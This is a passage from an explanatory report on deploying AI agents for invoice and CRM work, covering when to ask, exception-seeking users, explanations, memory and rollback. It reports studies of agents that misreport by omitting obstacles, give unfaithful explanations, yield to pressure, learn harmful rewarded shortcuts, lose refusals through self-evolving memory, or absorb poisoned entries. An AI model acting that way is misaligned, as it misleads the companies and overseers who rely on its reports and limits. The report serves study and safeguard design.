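The program should choose whichever is highest. Here are some invented utilities:

| | User wants a meeting | User doesn't want one |
|---|---|---|
| Act | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Ask | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Do nothing | 0.4 | 1.0 |

Asking and acting are equally good when 0.9*p* + 0.8(1 − *p*) = *p*, which gives *p* = 0.89. The same calculation for asking and doing nothing gives *p* = 0.29. LookOut should therefore do nothing when *p* is below 0.29, ask when it is between 0.29 and 0.89, and act when it is above 0.89.

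Maes and Kozierok's mail clerk already had two such thresholds, which users set by hand. In Horvitz's account, these thresholds depend on the user's situation. The threshold for acting rises if the user is concentrating on another task, because an unwanted calendar window then does more harm. If the user is in a hurry, failing to help does more harm, so the threshold falls.

Horvitz also recommended doing less when the program is unsure. If LookOut couldn't identify the day of a meeting, it opened the calendar at the right week and left the rest to the user. An invoice agent can similarly enter an invoice in the ledger and leave the payment on hold.

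### The price of a question

Doing nothing is rarely an option with invoices, since somebody has to deal with each one. This leaves a simpler choice between asking and acting. Let *p* be the chance that the agent's reading of the case is right, *L* the loss from a wrong action and *q* the cost of a question. Acting without asking has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *L*, while asking costs *q*. The agent should ask when

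*(1 − p) × L > q*, or equivalently *p < 1 − q/L*

If a wrong payment costs the company $400 and a question takes up $5 of a buyer's time, the agent should ask whenever its confidence is below 98.75 per cent (1 − 5/400). If the agent is 97 per cent sure of each of 1,000 invoices and acts on them all, about 30 will be wrong, costing $12,000, whereas asking about all of them would cost $5,000. At 99.5 per cent, acting would cost about $2,000 and asking would still cost $5,000.

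The rule assumes that asking prevents every error. If asking prevents only a share *r* of the errors, the agent should ask when *r* × (1 − *p*) × *L* > *q*. If a buyer catches only half the errors, the threshold falls to 97.5 per cent. Under this rule, the agent asks less often when buyers answer carelessly, so the company should check the quality of the answers before treating a drop in questions as a good sign.

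It also assumes that *p* is accurate. An agent that reports 99 per cent confidence but is right 95 per cent of the time will skip the question, even though acting has an expected cost of $20. A later section covers how to measure this mismatch. The other two numbers aren't constant. A wrong payment of €50,000 costs more than one of €50, and the fortieth question of the day probably gets a worse answer than the first. The agent may also have a cheaper option than asking or acting, such as searching the order notes.

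### Agents that ask too rarely or too late

An agent can apply such a rule only if it recognises that something is missing. In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) took 48 computer tasks and made part of the instructions vague or removed it. They ran every version with 20 combinations of five models and four harnesses (the programs around the models). The percentages below are averages over all 20 combinations.

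| Instructions | Completed the task | Obeyed the constraints | Did both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% |
| Context missing, such as which source to use | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% |
| Constraints missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% |

Agents that aren't given a goal mostly leave the work unfinished, and somebody will notice. If the constraints are missing, they finish as often as before but almost always do something they should not. Agents can't be expected to obey rules nobody has told them, but they could ask what they may do, and they rarely did. Across the incomplete versions, they requested information in 8.5 to 10.7 per cent of runs with three of the harnesses and in 26.6 per cent with the fourth, NullClaw. The harness affected the rate more than the model did, so a company may be able to get an agent to ask more questions without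 changing its model.

Nobody answered the agents' questions in these tests. Huang and colleagues estimated the effect of answers by replacing the result of each run in which the agent asked a question with the average result for the same model and harness on the complete instructions. The estimated success rate rose from 12.5 to 36.6 per cent when the goal was missing, but only from 0 to 3.2 per cent when constraints were missing. The invoice company should therefore write down its payment rules rather than rely on the agent to ask about them.

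The value of an answer also depends on when it arrives. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, express this as a limit:

*V(t) ≤ V(0) × (1 − C(t))*

Here *V(t)* is the value of the missing information at time *t*, and *C(t)* is the share of the agent's actions so far that depended on it. If half of those actions depended on a wrong guess, the answer is worth at most half of what it was worth at the start.

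Gulati and colleagues at the consultancy PwC tested how timing matters by giving agents missing information at fixed points in a run. In one set of tool-using tasks without a clear goal, agents succeeded at least once in three attempts on 80 per cent of tasks if they knew the goal from the start, and on 40 per cent if they never learned it. The success rate was 78 per cent when they learned the goal a tenth of the way through the run, and 50 per cent when they learned it three tenths of the way through. By seven tenths, learning the goal no longer helped.

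When the agent was missing an input, such as which data source to use, success fell more gradually as the answer came later. Success was 46 per cent with an early answer and 36 per cent with one halfway through, compared with 33 per cent with no answer. An answer near the end lowered it to 25 per cent, perhaps because the agent then tried to redo work it had almost finished. Some of these figures come from very few tasks, so the overall trends are more reliable than any single figure.

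In a further 300 sessions, agents could ask questions whenever they liked. GPT-5.2 asked in 52 per cent of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23 per cent and Gemini 3 Flash in none. Gulati and colleagues call GPT-5.2 an "over-clarifier". That seems harsh, because every task had something missing, even if agents could finish some of them anyway. The clearer fault was that GPT-5.2 and Claude asked too late to recover most of the value of knowing the goal. On average, GPT-5.2 asked its first question 43 per cent of the way through a run and Claude asked halfway through. All three models now have successors.

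### Questions that get a useful answer

Telling a model to ask when in doubt may not be enough. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, found that models with such instructions either asked about every request or asked questions too vague to recover the missing information. They instead trained models with two rewards, one based on how much the user's reply raises the probability that a separate, fixed model assigns to the correct answer, and another based on whether the request was ambiguous.

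*HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) tests directly for vague questions. Experts hid three to five pieces of information in each task, and a simulated human answered the agent only if its question targeted one of them. An agent would get no answer to "Is this invoice all right?" but would get one to "Did you agree to pay €320 for delivery on order 4471?", which a busy buyer could answer in one word.

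Extra questions can do harm beyond taking up time. *Asking What Matters* (2026) studied questions asked before programming work and found that their benefit disappeared because the replies also added irrelevant material to the model's input. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) takes an approach close to Horvitz's, in which the agent asks only if it expects the answer both to reduce its uncertainty about the user's goal and to improve its next tool calls.

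### Work that takes several turns of conversation

Salesforce, which sells customer relationship management (CRM) software, has tested how agents cope when information arrives in pieces. In *CRMArena-Pro*, Huang, Prabhakar and colleagues (2025) gave nine models 19 kinds of sales and service task in two simulated companies. In one version, the agent received the whole request at once. In the other, a language model played the user and released the details bit by bit, so the agent had to ask for the rest.

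The headline result, a fall from about 58 to 35 per cent of tasks, combines figures from two different companies. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, fell from 54.1 to 35.1 per cent in the company that sold to businesses and from 58.3 to 30.0 per cent in the one that sold to consumers. On tasks that follow a set workflow, where agents otherwise did best, its score fell from 90 to 40 per cent in the consumer company.

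Huang and colleagues read 20 of the model's failed conversations. The agent had not collected all the information it needed in nine of them, and the simulated user was at fault in only one. The better models also tended to ask more questions, which fits the idea that asking helps, though these models may simply be better at both asking questions and completing tasks.

Newer models score far higher on newer tests. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (Banerjee, Lan and Cao, 2026) tested 16 systems on 555 tasks with simulated users. The systems completed between 64.3 and 83.6 per cent of the tasks, and Gemini 3.8 Flash scored highest. Customer support was by far the hardest area, with an average of 56.4 per cent and a best score of 68.0 per cent. *Salesforce Koa* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2026) reports a score of 91 per cent for GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash on a set of 97 CRM conversations.

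The newer tasks are probably much easier, so the difference between 35 and 91 per cent is not a reliable measure of improvement. GPT-4.1, which came out shortly before CRMArena-Pro, scored 82 per cent on the 97 conversations. All three tests also come from Salesforce, and nobody seems to have run the newest models on the original one. Scale Labs has kept one general test of long conversations, MultiChallenge, stable across generations of models. Google's Gemini models nearly doubled their score on it, reaching 65.67 with Gemini 3 Pro, while GPT-5.1 Thinking gained only 0.22 points over GPT-5 Thinking. These models are from 2025, but their scores suggest that models have improved at conversation, though unevenly.

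### Users who press for an exception

A supplier may write, "Your director promised we'd have the money today, please just send it." A scripted robot can't respond to this. An agent's model processes the message in the same input as the company's rules, and it may send the payment even if the rules forbid it.

CRMArena-Pro provides some indirect evidence. Its simulated users also asked for information they were not entitled to, such as other customers' order details and unpublished prices. With ordinary instructions, none of the nine models refused more than 3 per cent of these requests. An explicit instruction to decline them helped, but seven of the nine models refused less often when the request came over several turns than when it came in a single message. GPT-4o's refusal rate fell from 34.2 to 26.7 per cent. Huang and colleagues suggest that the instruction has less effect as the conversation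 goes on.

The instruction also lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's success on legitimate customer requests in a single message, from 38.8 to 33.1 per cent. These are old models, but their users simply asked, and a user who argues, flatters or invents a promise from the director would presumably have more success.

More recent systems are better at obeying prohibitions. In CRM-Agent-Bench, 165 tasks forbade a particular action, a change to a protected record or the use of someone else's data. Agents obeyed every prohibition in 91.2 per cent of trials, counting blocked attempts as breaches, but they obeyed every prohibition and completed the rest of the task in only 66.8 per cent. If a supplier asks for early payment and a copy of an old invoice, the agent has to refuse the first request and still fulfil the second.

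Even the 91.2 per cent figure is hard to interpret. As Banerjee and colleagues note, an agent may avoid a forbidden action because it refused, failed before reaching that step, or never had access to the tool. The figure also covers many kinds of prohibition, so it doesn't show how often an agent gives in to a user who insists.

It is safer to make sure the agent can't grant the exception. Calvanese and colleagues describe a purchasing process in which all orders and payments go through a central system that requires approval by two people. Someone could talk an agent in that process into requesting a payment, but the agent couldn't make the payment without that approval. It could still promise the supplier that the money is on its way. A later section discusses who is liable for such promises.

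### Why a fluent explanation may be wrong

When a manager asks why an agent held an invoice, the model composes an answer from the rules, the record of the run and the question. It produces this answer as it does any other text, by generating a likely continuation, so the reason it gives may not be the one that led to the hold.

Suppose an invoice is 4 per cent too high and also shows a new address for the supplier. The agent holds it and later gives the address as its reason. The manager confirms the address by telephone and releases the payment. If the agent actually held the invoice because of the total, the manager has checked the wrong thing, and the overcharge goes through.

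One way to test an explanation is to change the supposed cause and run the case again. The company could give the agent a copy of the invoice with the old address, and repeat the test several times because the agent's choices vary between runs. If it still holds the invoice, the new address wasn't necessary for the decision. Testing every case this way is too expensive, but testing a sample is reasonable.

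Calvanese and colleagues treat sound explanations of this kind as an open research problem. An agent's log shows which action came first, but the earlier action need not have caused the later one. Existing methods for explaining AI also tend to deal with a single model's output, whereas an agent's behaviour depends on earlier actions, limits and what it has learned from other cases.

The reasoning that a model writes before it acts seems like better evidence, since the model has not yet had to justify anything, but this reasoning may be getting less useful. eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that OpenAI calls the model its most aligned to date and found it more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to stay within its authorised scope, but that it is harder to monitor through its written reasoning.

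An explanation is more useful to a reviewer if it doesn't depend on trusting the agent's account of itself. For example, if an agent reports, "The order has no delivery charge, and I found no message approving one," a clerk can check both claims in the order and the mailbox. This explanation also suggests what to do next, which Calvanese and colleagues consider part of a good explanation.

Not everyone should receive an agent's full explanations, because Calvanese and colleagues warn that they can leak business data to outsiders. For example, if the agent tells a supplier that it held an invoice for exceeding a 2 per cent tolerance, the supplier learns that it can overcharge by 1.9 per cent without triggering a hold.

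### Reports that leave out an obstacle

An agent's final message can sound right even when the agent has made a mistake. In one CRM-Agent-Bench run, an agent processed a customer's $15.50 purchase twice. Its reply and the type and order of its actions were fine, but the customer ended up with 310 loyalty points instead of 155. For four systems that Banerjee and colleagues examined closely, judging the replies alone would have overstated the success rate by 10.5 to 11 percentage points.

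A report can also mislead without containing a false statement, if the agent leaves out an obstacle that blocked part of its work. For the invoice company, such an omission is worse than a visible failure. If the warehouse system is down for a day, the agent can't retrieve receipts for about 500 of the month's 10,000 invoices. If the agent reports the problem, the company has 500 exceptions to review. If it instead writes "Price and total match the order, payment scheduled" on each invoice, every word is true, but the company has approved 500 payments without knowing whether the goods arrived. Nobody has a reason to check those payments until a department complains about missing goods.

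The company can instruct the agent to list everything it could not do, but shouldn't rely on what the agent writes for checks that must happen every time. A program can use the log of tool calls to fill in a short form, with one line each for the order, the receipt and the bank account, and refuse to schedule a payment while any line is empty. This would catch the missing receipts on the first invoice. The program should also compare the order numbers, in case the agent retrieved the receipt for a different order.

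## How an agent learns after it is put to work

An agent learns only if someone has built in a way to carry information from one case to later ones. Suppose a clerk tells the invoice agent that a supplier has changed its name, and the agent replies, "Thanks, I'll remember that." Unless the program around the model saves the message, the agent will have the same trouble with the supplier's next invoice. Duan, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *DoppelVet*, observe that many agents still use the same parameters and instructions for every task.

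### Four ways to keep a lesson

| Route | What the system keeps | What triggers a change | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts and corrections | Short notes, which the program adds to the model's input when they seem relevant | A person corrects the agent, or the agent writes a note after a case | Delete the note and any notes that depend on it |
| Procedures | A list of steps or a small program for one kind of task | The agent finishes a task and saves its method | Restore the previous version of the procedure |
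| Demonstrations | A recording of a person doing the task, with a description of each step | Someone records the task | Remove the recording and the description |
| Further training | New values for the model's parameters | Developers, or an automatic schedule, train the model on past cases | Return to a saved copy of the model |

Duan and colleagues classify Agent Workflow Memory, a 2024 system, as a design that organises experience into reusable procedures. For a partial delivery, such a procedure might be to find the order, request the warehouse receipt, compare the quantities, record what arrived and leave the order open. Some systems save procedures as program code, which a later section covers.

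Notes, procedures and demonstrations reach the model through its input, so a person can read them and remove one without touching the others. Further training is much harder to undo selectively because it changes a very large number of parameters, and no single parameter holds a particular lesson, such as one about a supplier. If the company restores last month's copy of the model to remove one bad habit, it also loses everything useful the model has learned since.

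### Changing one case or all later ones

Calvanese and colleagues distinguish adaptation, such as accepting one part delivery, from evolution, such as accepting part deliveries as a rule. The two need different safeguards. An agent has to adapt while a case is open, often with incomplete information and little time, so the company needs monitoring and a way to handle exceptions as they arise. A lasting change can wait for better evidence. Calvanese and colleagues want someone to look for the pattern across many cases, check that it isn't noise, find out whether the new method caused the better results, and introduce the method without disrupting work in progress.

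Ideally, adaptation leads to evolution. If clerks have resolved 40 part deliveries in the same way, their method is a good candidate for a standing procedure, which would leave the agent fewer odd cases to adapt to. But some adaptations should never become permanent, because the reason for them applied to only one case. An agent's memory may store both kinds as the same sort of short sentence, and this is the source of much of the harm described below.

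### What agents gain from well-organised rules

*Organizational Memory for Agentic Business Process Execution* (Kirchdorfer, Rebmann and colleagues, 2026) proposes keeping a company's rules in a single store for all its agents. Each entry, called a process atom, contains one rule, the document it came from, the situations it applies to, the required action and the reason for it. A program compares every new entry with the existing ones to find duplicates and conflicts, and an expert then accepts, edits or rejects it. If the company lowers its tolerance for price differences from €250 to €100, someone changes one entry and every agent receives the new figure.

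Researchers tested the idea with an agent that handles employees' purchase requests. The agent had to create an order request with the right details or refuse if the purchase broke a rule. Eleven rules were spread across five invented company documents, and four irrelevant documents served as distractions. The agent received each of ten requests four times, with three levels of access to the rules. The table gives the share of correct outcomes.

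| Access to the rules | GPT-4.1 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 30% |
| The five document passages most similar to the request | 70% | 80% |
| Organisational memory | 88% | 95% |

Similarity search missed a relevant rule when an employee asked for notebooks without giving a cost centre, the code for the department or project that pays. The company's finance policy requires a cost centre for every purchase, but a sentence about budget control doesn't resemble a request for notebooks, so the agent created the order. The memory also supplies general rules, not only those that match the request. Most of the errors that remained with the memory were refusals of permitted purchases, which Kirchdorfer and colleagues trace to an entry that covered too many situations.

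With only ten requests, one that fails every time lowers the score by ten percentage points. The experiment also didn't test the simplest alternative, giving the agent all nine documents. Kirchdorfer and colleagues, who work for the process software maker SAP Signavio, consider that unrealistic in a large enterprise, but a smaller company might be able to do it. More importantly for learning, every rule came from a document written in advance. Their design allows repeated corrections by staff to become new entries, but they didn't test this. The gain therefore supports organising written rules well, but it doesn't show that an agent can safely work out rules from its own cases.

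### Showing the agent how to do a task

Some knowledge isn't in any document, but a person can record it by doing the task. *ShowUI-Aloha* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that records the screen along with every click and keystroke. A program merges the raw events into meaningful actions, so that six key presses become one typed word, and marks on a screenshot where the person clicked. For each step, a model then describes what is on the screen, what the person probably intends, what the person does and what should happen next. The agent uses these descriptions as guidance for similar tasks, so it can still work when a window has moved or a file has a different name.

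Zhang and colleagues tested an agent on 361 desktop tasks. For each task, a person first demonstrated a variant with different files or details, and the agent then had one attempt at the real task. It completed 217 of them, or 60.1 per cent. On a subset of 30 tasks, it completed 19 with the demonstrations and 11 without them. This small test is more informative than comparing the 60.1 per cent with other agents' published scores, because those agents had no demonstrations and could earn partial credit.

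In one task, the agent had to update a file in a shared code project. An unguided agent edited the file correctly but never copied it into the project folder, then repeatedly tried to submit a change that wasn't there. The demonstration included the missing step. Office work has many steps like this that people in a department know but haven't written down. However, the agent did worst on tasks that involved several applications, as invoices usually do, completing 35 of 93.

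Demonstrations also help on phones. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *LearnAct*, assembled 2,252 offline tasks and 101 tasks in live apps, and built a system that finds relevant demonstrations and extracts what an agent can use from them. With this system, Gemini 2.5 Pro's score rose from 38.5 to 58.9 per cent. UI-TARS-7B-SFT, a smaller model trained for screen work, completed 32.8 per cent of the live tasks, up from 18.1 per cent. Newer models probably need less help with common software, but any model still needs a demonstration or description of a company's private practices.

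### Training a model on new screens

When a company replaces its accounting program, it could train the agent's model on the new screens, but the model may then forget the ones it learned earlier. *GUI-AC* (Lin, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studied this problem by training a small model to locate the right button or field for an instruction, first on phone screens, then on desktop screens, then on web pages.

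The model makes four attempts at each instruction, and each attempt earns a reward *r* for how well it matches the correct element. Training compares the attempts with one another:

*A = (r − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards*

Attempts with a positive *A* become more likely and those with a negative *A* less likely. To keep training stable, the standard method stops raising an attempt's probability once it has grown by a fixed share, here 20 per cent. This slows learning on unfamiliar screens, where the correct answer is often one that the model considers unlikely. For better-than-average attempts that the model considered unlikely, GUI-AC therefore uses a looser limit:

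*limit = 0.2 × (1 + 3 × (1 − p))*

Here *p* is the share of the four attempts that scored well. If only one did, *p* is 0.25 and the limit rises to 65 per cent. GUI-AC also adds up to 20 per cent to the penalty for poor attempts in which the model was confident.

After all three stages, the model found the right element in 84.0 per cent of cases on a standard test, compared with 81.7 per cent for the best earlier method. The gain is modest, and the test measures finding elements on a screen rather than completing tasks. The results also show forgetting in GUI-Actor, an older method that trains on labelled examples. It found 76.4 per cent of phone icons after the phone stage but only 70.7 per cent after the desktop and web stages. With GUI-AC, the figure rose from 81.2 to 82.4 per cent.

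A company that trains its own model should keep a set of old tasks and repeat them after every round of training. Trial-and-error training also needs a safe copy of the software to practise in, so that an agent learning to handle payments doesn't make real ones by mistake. Hu and colleagues say this kind of training should be used only when the agent can interact safely and there is a suitable reward.

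### How a temporary correction miscodes 200 invoices

Suppose the invoice company moves its warehouse in March and April. A packaging supplier sends about 50 invoices a month, which the agent normally books to cost centre 4100, the warehouse. At the beginning of March, a clerk corrects one of them: "Book this to 7300, the moving project pays for packaging until the end of April." The agent changes the invoice and saves a note:

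```
Invoices from this packaging supplier go to cost centre 7300.
```

For two months the note gives the right result. From May to August, the agent books another 200 invoices, averaging €600 each, to a project that no longer exists, which puts €120,000 in the wrong place. The supplier, the totals and the bank account are all correct, so none of the company's seven rules stops an invoice. The warehouse manager sees costs below budget and has little reason to complain. An accountant finds the error in September when trying to close the project.

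*The Memory Trap* (2026) describes this mistake formally. Let *c₀* be the situation in which the agent learned something and *x* the situation it now faces. If the note keeps its context, an agent that follows it exactly acts on it only when *x = c₀*. If the note has lost its context, the agent acts on it everywhere, and its rate of harmful actions rises from zero to

*P(x ≠ c₀)*

Of the 300 packaging invoices between March and August, 200 arrived after the move, so the note was wrong for two thirds of them. An agent can also save a note with the correct limits and then apply it too widely. A person reading the notes will find the missing end date, but only a test of the agent's behaviour will show that it ignores an end date the note includes.

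An agent may also form overly general rules when it condenses several experiences into one memory. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) describes an agent in a simulated science laboratory that stored the advice to look for a heat source whenever a task asked it to change a substance's state, which is poor advice for freezing water. An agent can also misapply what it learned about one person to others. In *MemSyco-Bench* (2026), a user likes to decide quickly once a workable option appears, and the agent may wrongly apply this preference to a decision that several people share.

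One remedy is to sort corrections before saving them. *MindMemOS* (2026), a design for agent memory, distinguishes corrections that apply only to the current task, in a particular situation, or in the long term. It doesn't save the first kind as new memories. The clerk's correction applies in a particular situation, the warehouse move, so the agent should save it only together with that situation.

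### Rules that outlive a policy change

A note can also be correct when the agent saves it and become wrong later. If the company lowers its price tolerance from 2 to 1 per cent, an old note that a 1.8 per cent difference is acceptable for a certain supplier may stay in memory. *PACMI* (2026) explains that searching by relevance doesn't solve this, because the outdated note is still about the right topic and the program keeps retrieving it.

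Models do not reliably notice when new information conflicts with what they remember. In *STALE*, Chao, Bai and colleagues (2026) wrote 400 scenarios in which new information made an earlier belief out of date. For each, they tested whether models noticed the change, rejected a question that assumed the old state, and used the new information without a reminder. Models often accepted outdated assumptions in questions and had difficulty recognizing that one change can make related memories invalid. For example, when a supplier moves to another country, its tax treatment and currency may change along with its address.

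PACMI also points out that old memories can still be useful, so deleting every outdated note would be a mistake. An auditor who asks in October why the agent accepted a 1.8 per cent difference in March needs the rule that was in force in March. The company can keep the old rule with its start and end dates and make sure the agent doesn't receive it for new invoices.

### When success is the wrong measure

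What an agent learns from its results depends on how someone scores them. A company might score its agent on how quickly it closes each invoice. The agent can close a case in a minute by accepting a supplier's explanation of an extra charge, whereas asking the buyer keeps the case open for two days. If the agent then looks through its successful cases for guidance, it will find many in which it didn't ask the buyer.

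Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, tested how readily models repeat a harmful shortcut that has earned good feedback. They wrote 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, each with a history of such feedback. In customer service, for example, refunds had coincided with high ratings, so an agent might offer a refund that nobody had requested. Several leading models of the time took the harmful shortcut in more than 60 per cent of cases. None of the seven models tested took it in any case without the history.

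Since Shao and colleagues wrote the histories to contain a misleading pattern, the figures don't show how often one would develop in ordinary work. They also simulated a customer service agent over 100 conversations, and there a misleading pattern developed without being written in. The agent's behaviour was stable until around the sixtieth conversation, when it suddenly became much worse. It had granted an unreasonable refund shortly before and received a high rating for it. One rewarded mistake seems to have been enough to cause the change, so a check the agent passed last month is weak evidence about how it will behave if its memory has changed since.

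Shao and colleagues then told the models to treat memories as references and to decide independently. This lowered the average rate of harmful choices from 71.8 to 51.4 per cent. The instruction is easy to add and worth including, but most of the problem remains. Changing how the agent's work is scored would help more. If the company counts an invoice as a success only if nobody has to correct it within, say, 60 days, a quick but wrong payment no longer looks like a good example.

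### Losing caution through experience

Agents can become less safe even if nothing in their experience is harmful. Shao and colleagues had a coding agent work through ordinary programming problems for three rounds and save notes on the strategies it found. Its refusal rate for requests for malicious code fell from 99.4 per cent to 54.4 per cent, although the model had not changed, only the notes in its input. Telling the agent to treat the notes as references raised the rate only to 66.9 per cent.

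Further training can also make an agent less safe. *A Cross-Scenario Survey and Analysis of Self-Evolving Multimodal Agents* (2026) reports that one screen agent, SEAgent, completed unsafe actions in 39.5 per cent of test cases before it trained itself and 55.3 per cent afterwards. Shao and colleagues found that this agent also no longer tended to avoid phishing pages. When they gave another self-trained model extra safety training, its rate of safe answers rose only from 59.5 to 62.75 per cent, still below its rate before self-training.

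*SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) paired each learning agent with a copy that could not save anything, to separate the effect of learning from ordinary variation. Both worked as personal assistants for a fictional user, with access to emails, calendars and financial records. The learning agents could change their standing instructions, memory or tools, and ordinary feedback pushed them to be faster and more complete. In later tasks, they completed 47.2 per cent of the work, while the copies completed 35.7 per cent.

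Learning agents broke a safety rule in 316 of 720 tests, while copies that did not learn broke none. This contrast exaggerates the danger, because Das and colleagues searched for tasks in which the learning agent failed and its copy did not. Across all the versions they tried during the search, the learning agents failed in 1,105 of 3,435 attempts (32.2 per cent) and the copies in 833 (24.3 per cent). This comparison gives a fairer estimate of the effect of learning, but neither figure predicts the failure rate in everyday use, because the search was still aimed at finding failures.

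The failures Das and colleagues describe would be easy to miss in an office. Some agents treated a demand for speed as permission to skip a confirmation. One wrote a tool that hid sensitive details only if the user asked, when it should have done so by default. Saved tools and procedures led to failures in 55.8 per cent of the selected tests, changes to standing instructions in 38.8 per cent and changes to memory in 37.1 per cent. A faulty tool is particularly hard to spot because the agent's reasoning can look harmless when the fault is inside the tool.

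### False entries in memory

Someone may also put false information into an agent's memory on purpose. Xie, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *MemEvoBench*, study this along with errors that enter memory by accident, through faulty tool results or feedback from people who reward convenient answers. They stress that damaging entries are usually hard to spot because most of the content is accurate, but a warning is missing or a threshold has changed. After acting on such an entry, an agent may save its action as further experience, which makes the error appear to have several independent sources.

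Xie and colleagues found that safety instructions alone were not a sufficient defence. An invoice agent should also record the source of each piece of information. If a supplier writes that the company has agreed to pay its delivery charges from now on, the agent can attach the message to the case, but it shouldn't save the claim as a rule unless the purchasing department confirms it.

### Approving and reversing a learned change

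The safest arrangement is to let the agent propose lasting changes without letting it make them. For the cost-centre correction, a good proposal would look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Proposed change | Book this supplier's packaging invoices to 7300 for deliveries from 1 March to 30 April |
| Source | Clerk's correction of 2 March, confirmed by the manager of the moving project |
| Test on past cases | 150 invoices from December to February stay at 4100; a test invoice for a delivery in May also stays at 4100 |
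| Approval | The finance manager who is responsible for cost centres |
| Version number | Memory version 48, which replaces version 47 |
| Expiry date | 30 June, to allow for late invoices |
| Rollback | Return to version 47 and list every invoice that the agent booked with the new note |

The agent's original note, which had no dates, would not have reached this stage. In the test on past cases, it would have moved all 150 earlier invoices from 4100 to 7300, although staff had accepted every one of them at 4100. A genuine change of policy would also alter old results, so this alone doesn't prove the note wrong. But the finance manager would see how far the change reaches and would naturally ask when it ends. The test invoice for May would have exposed the mistake directly. Calvanese and colleagues similarly suggest that agents simulate the expected outcome to justify the changes they propose.

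A test that looks only at final results can miss a harmful change. For example, two notes may both lead the agent to post the right invoices in the same number of steps, even though one makes it skip the warehouse receipt. Duan and colleagues prove more generally that if a check receives identical information about two changes, it must give both the same verdict, whatever its threshold. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey, likewise states that evidence of an agent's capability is not evidence of its safety.

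Duan and colleagues' method, DoppelVet, therefore compares a proposed change to the agent's memory with an alternative that earns the same score through visibly different behaviour. It runs the agent with each change from the same starting point, then asks a model which behaviour is less safe. It asks twice, reversing the order, because models can favour whichever option they see first. If DoppelVet finds no suitable alternative or the two answers conflict, it leaves the memory unchanged.

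In customer service conversations, the method's average score for ranking harmful changes above harmless ones rose from 0.681 to 0.826, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. In small grid worlds, where simulated agents updated themselves ten times, the share of runs that became less safe at some point fell from 30.39 to 0.43 per cent. The customer service result is the better guide for an office, and a score of 0.826 means a person still needs to review the proposed changes.

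With 1,500 exceptions a month, that person doesn't have time to review every correction. Most corrections should change only one invoice. The agent could propose a lasting change only after staff have made the same correction several times, or when a clerk explicitly says that it should apply in future. Kirchdorfer and colleagues would send each proposal to the department that owns the rule, so purchasing decides on price differences and finance on payments. Suspending a rule should be easier than adding one. Any clerk who sees the agent misusing a note should be able to switch the note off at once, and the owner can decide later whether to restore it.

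Rollback takes more than deleting the note. The 200 invoices are still in the wrong cost centre, and the company can find them quickly only if the program recorded which version of the memory the agent used for each one. Other notes may depend on the bad one, such as a note that the supplier's freight charges go to 7300 too. PACMI tracks these dependencies so that withdrawing one memory also flags those that depend on it. Accountants should correct the 200 ledger entries before the agent resumes work on this supplier. Otherwise it may look up how the company booked the last few packaging invoices, find 7300 on all of them, and learn the same mistake again.

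## Scripts and agents on the same task, and turning agent runs into scripts

An agent can read an unusual email, ask a buyer about it and store the answer for later, but most invoices need none of this. A company can use either a script or an agent for routine cases, and a few researchers have tried both on the same task. The scripts were faster and made fewer mistakes, but they took much longer to build in the one comparison that measured development time. In several newer systems, an agent works out a procedure once and a script repeats it.

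### Three practice tasks

*Are LLM Agents the New RPA?* (Průcha, Matoušková and Strnad, 2025) compared scripts the researchers built in UiPath with Anthropic's screen agent, running on Claude Sonnet 4. The researchers took three tasks from a website where RPA developers practise. In the first, the automation copies employee data from a spreadsheet into a web form whose fields change places every round. In the second, it monitors an invented share price and reports when the price drops below $70. The third is a small version of the invoice company's work. A web page lists four invoices in random order. For each one, the automation reads two fields from the page and four more from an image of the invoice, then saves them to a file.

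| Task | Script: successes and average time | Agent: successes and average time | Time to build the script | Time to instruct the agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web form | 10 of 10, 140 seconds | 0 of 1 | 40 minutes | Never succeeded |
| Share price | 10 of 10, 54 seconds | 9 of 10, 110 seconds | 38 minutes | 10 minutes |
| Four invoices | 10 of 10, 20 seconds | 6 of 10, 203 seconds | 240 minutes | 15 minutes |

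Průcha and colleagues ran the web form task only once because the agent's software froze during it, and refreshing the software erased the record of the agent's actions. Before the freeze, the agent had found the right fields even though they kept moving. On the invoice task, it sometimes opened a spreadsheet program it didn't need, which usually ruined the run.

The agent often froze when given short instructions, so the researchers switched to complete step-by-step instructions. For the invoices, they also had Claude rewrite the instructions. A person had therefore already worked out most of the procedure, which left the agent less to decide.

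The agent was clearly slower on both tasks that it completed, but the evidence on reliability is weaker. If the agent and the script were equally reliable on the invoices, a gap at least as wide as ten successes to six would still occur by chance about 9 per cent of the time (Fisher's exact test, *p* = 0.087).

### Medical reports from a laboratory portal

*Performance, Scalability and Maintenance* (Schulz, Buchaim and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger comparison on a real process, a breast specialist's search for her patients' mammography and ultrasound reports on a laboratory's website. The script was a Python program, and the agent used Gemini 2.5 Flash-lite, a small and cheap model. Both controlled a browser and had to download those reports from 2024 and 2025 but not other documents, such as similarly titled letters about preparation for surgery. Each ran the search for the same 69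 patients twice, a week apart.

| Both rounds together | Script | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions to download or skip a document | 98.90% | 96.49% |
| Reports missed, out of 142 | 0 | 5 |
| Wrong downloads, out of 314 documents to skip | 5 | 11 |
| Average time per patient | 16 seconds | 207 seconds |
| Cost per report | $0.030 | $0.187 |

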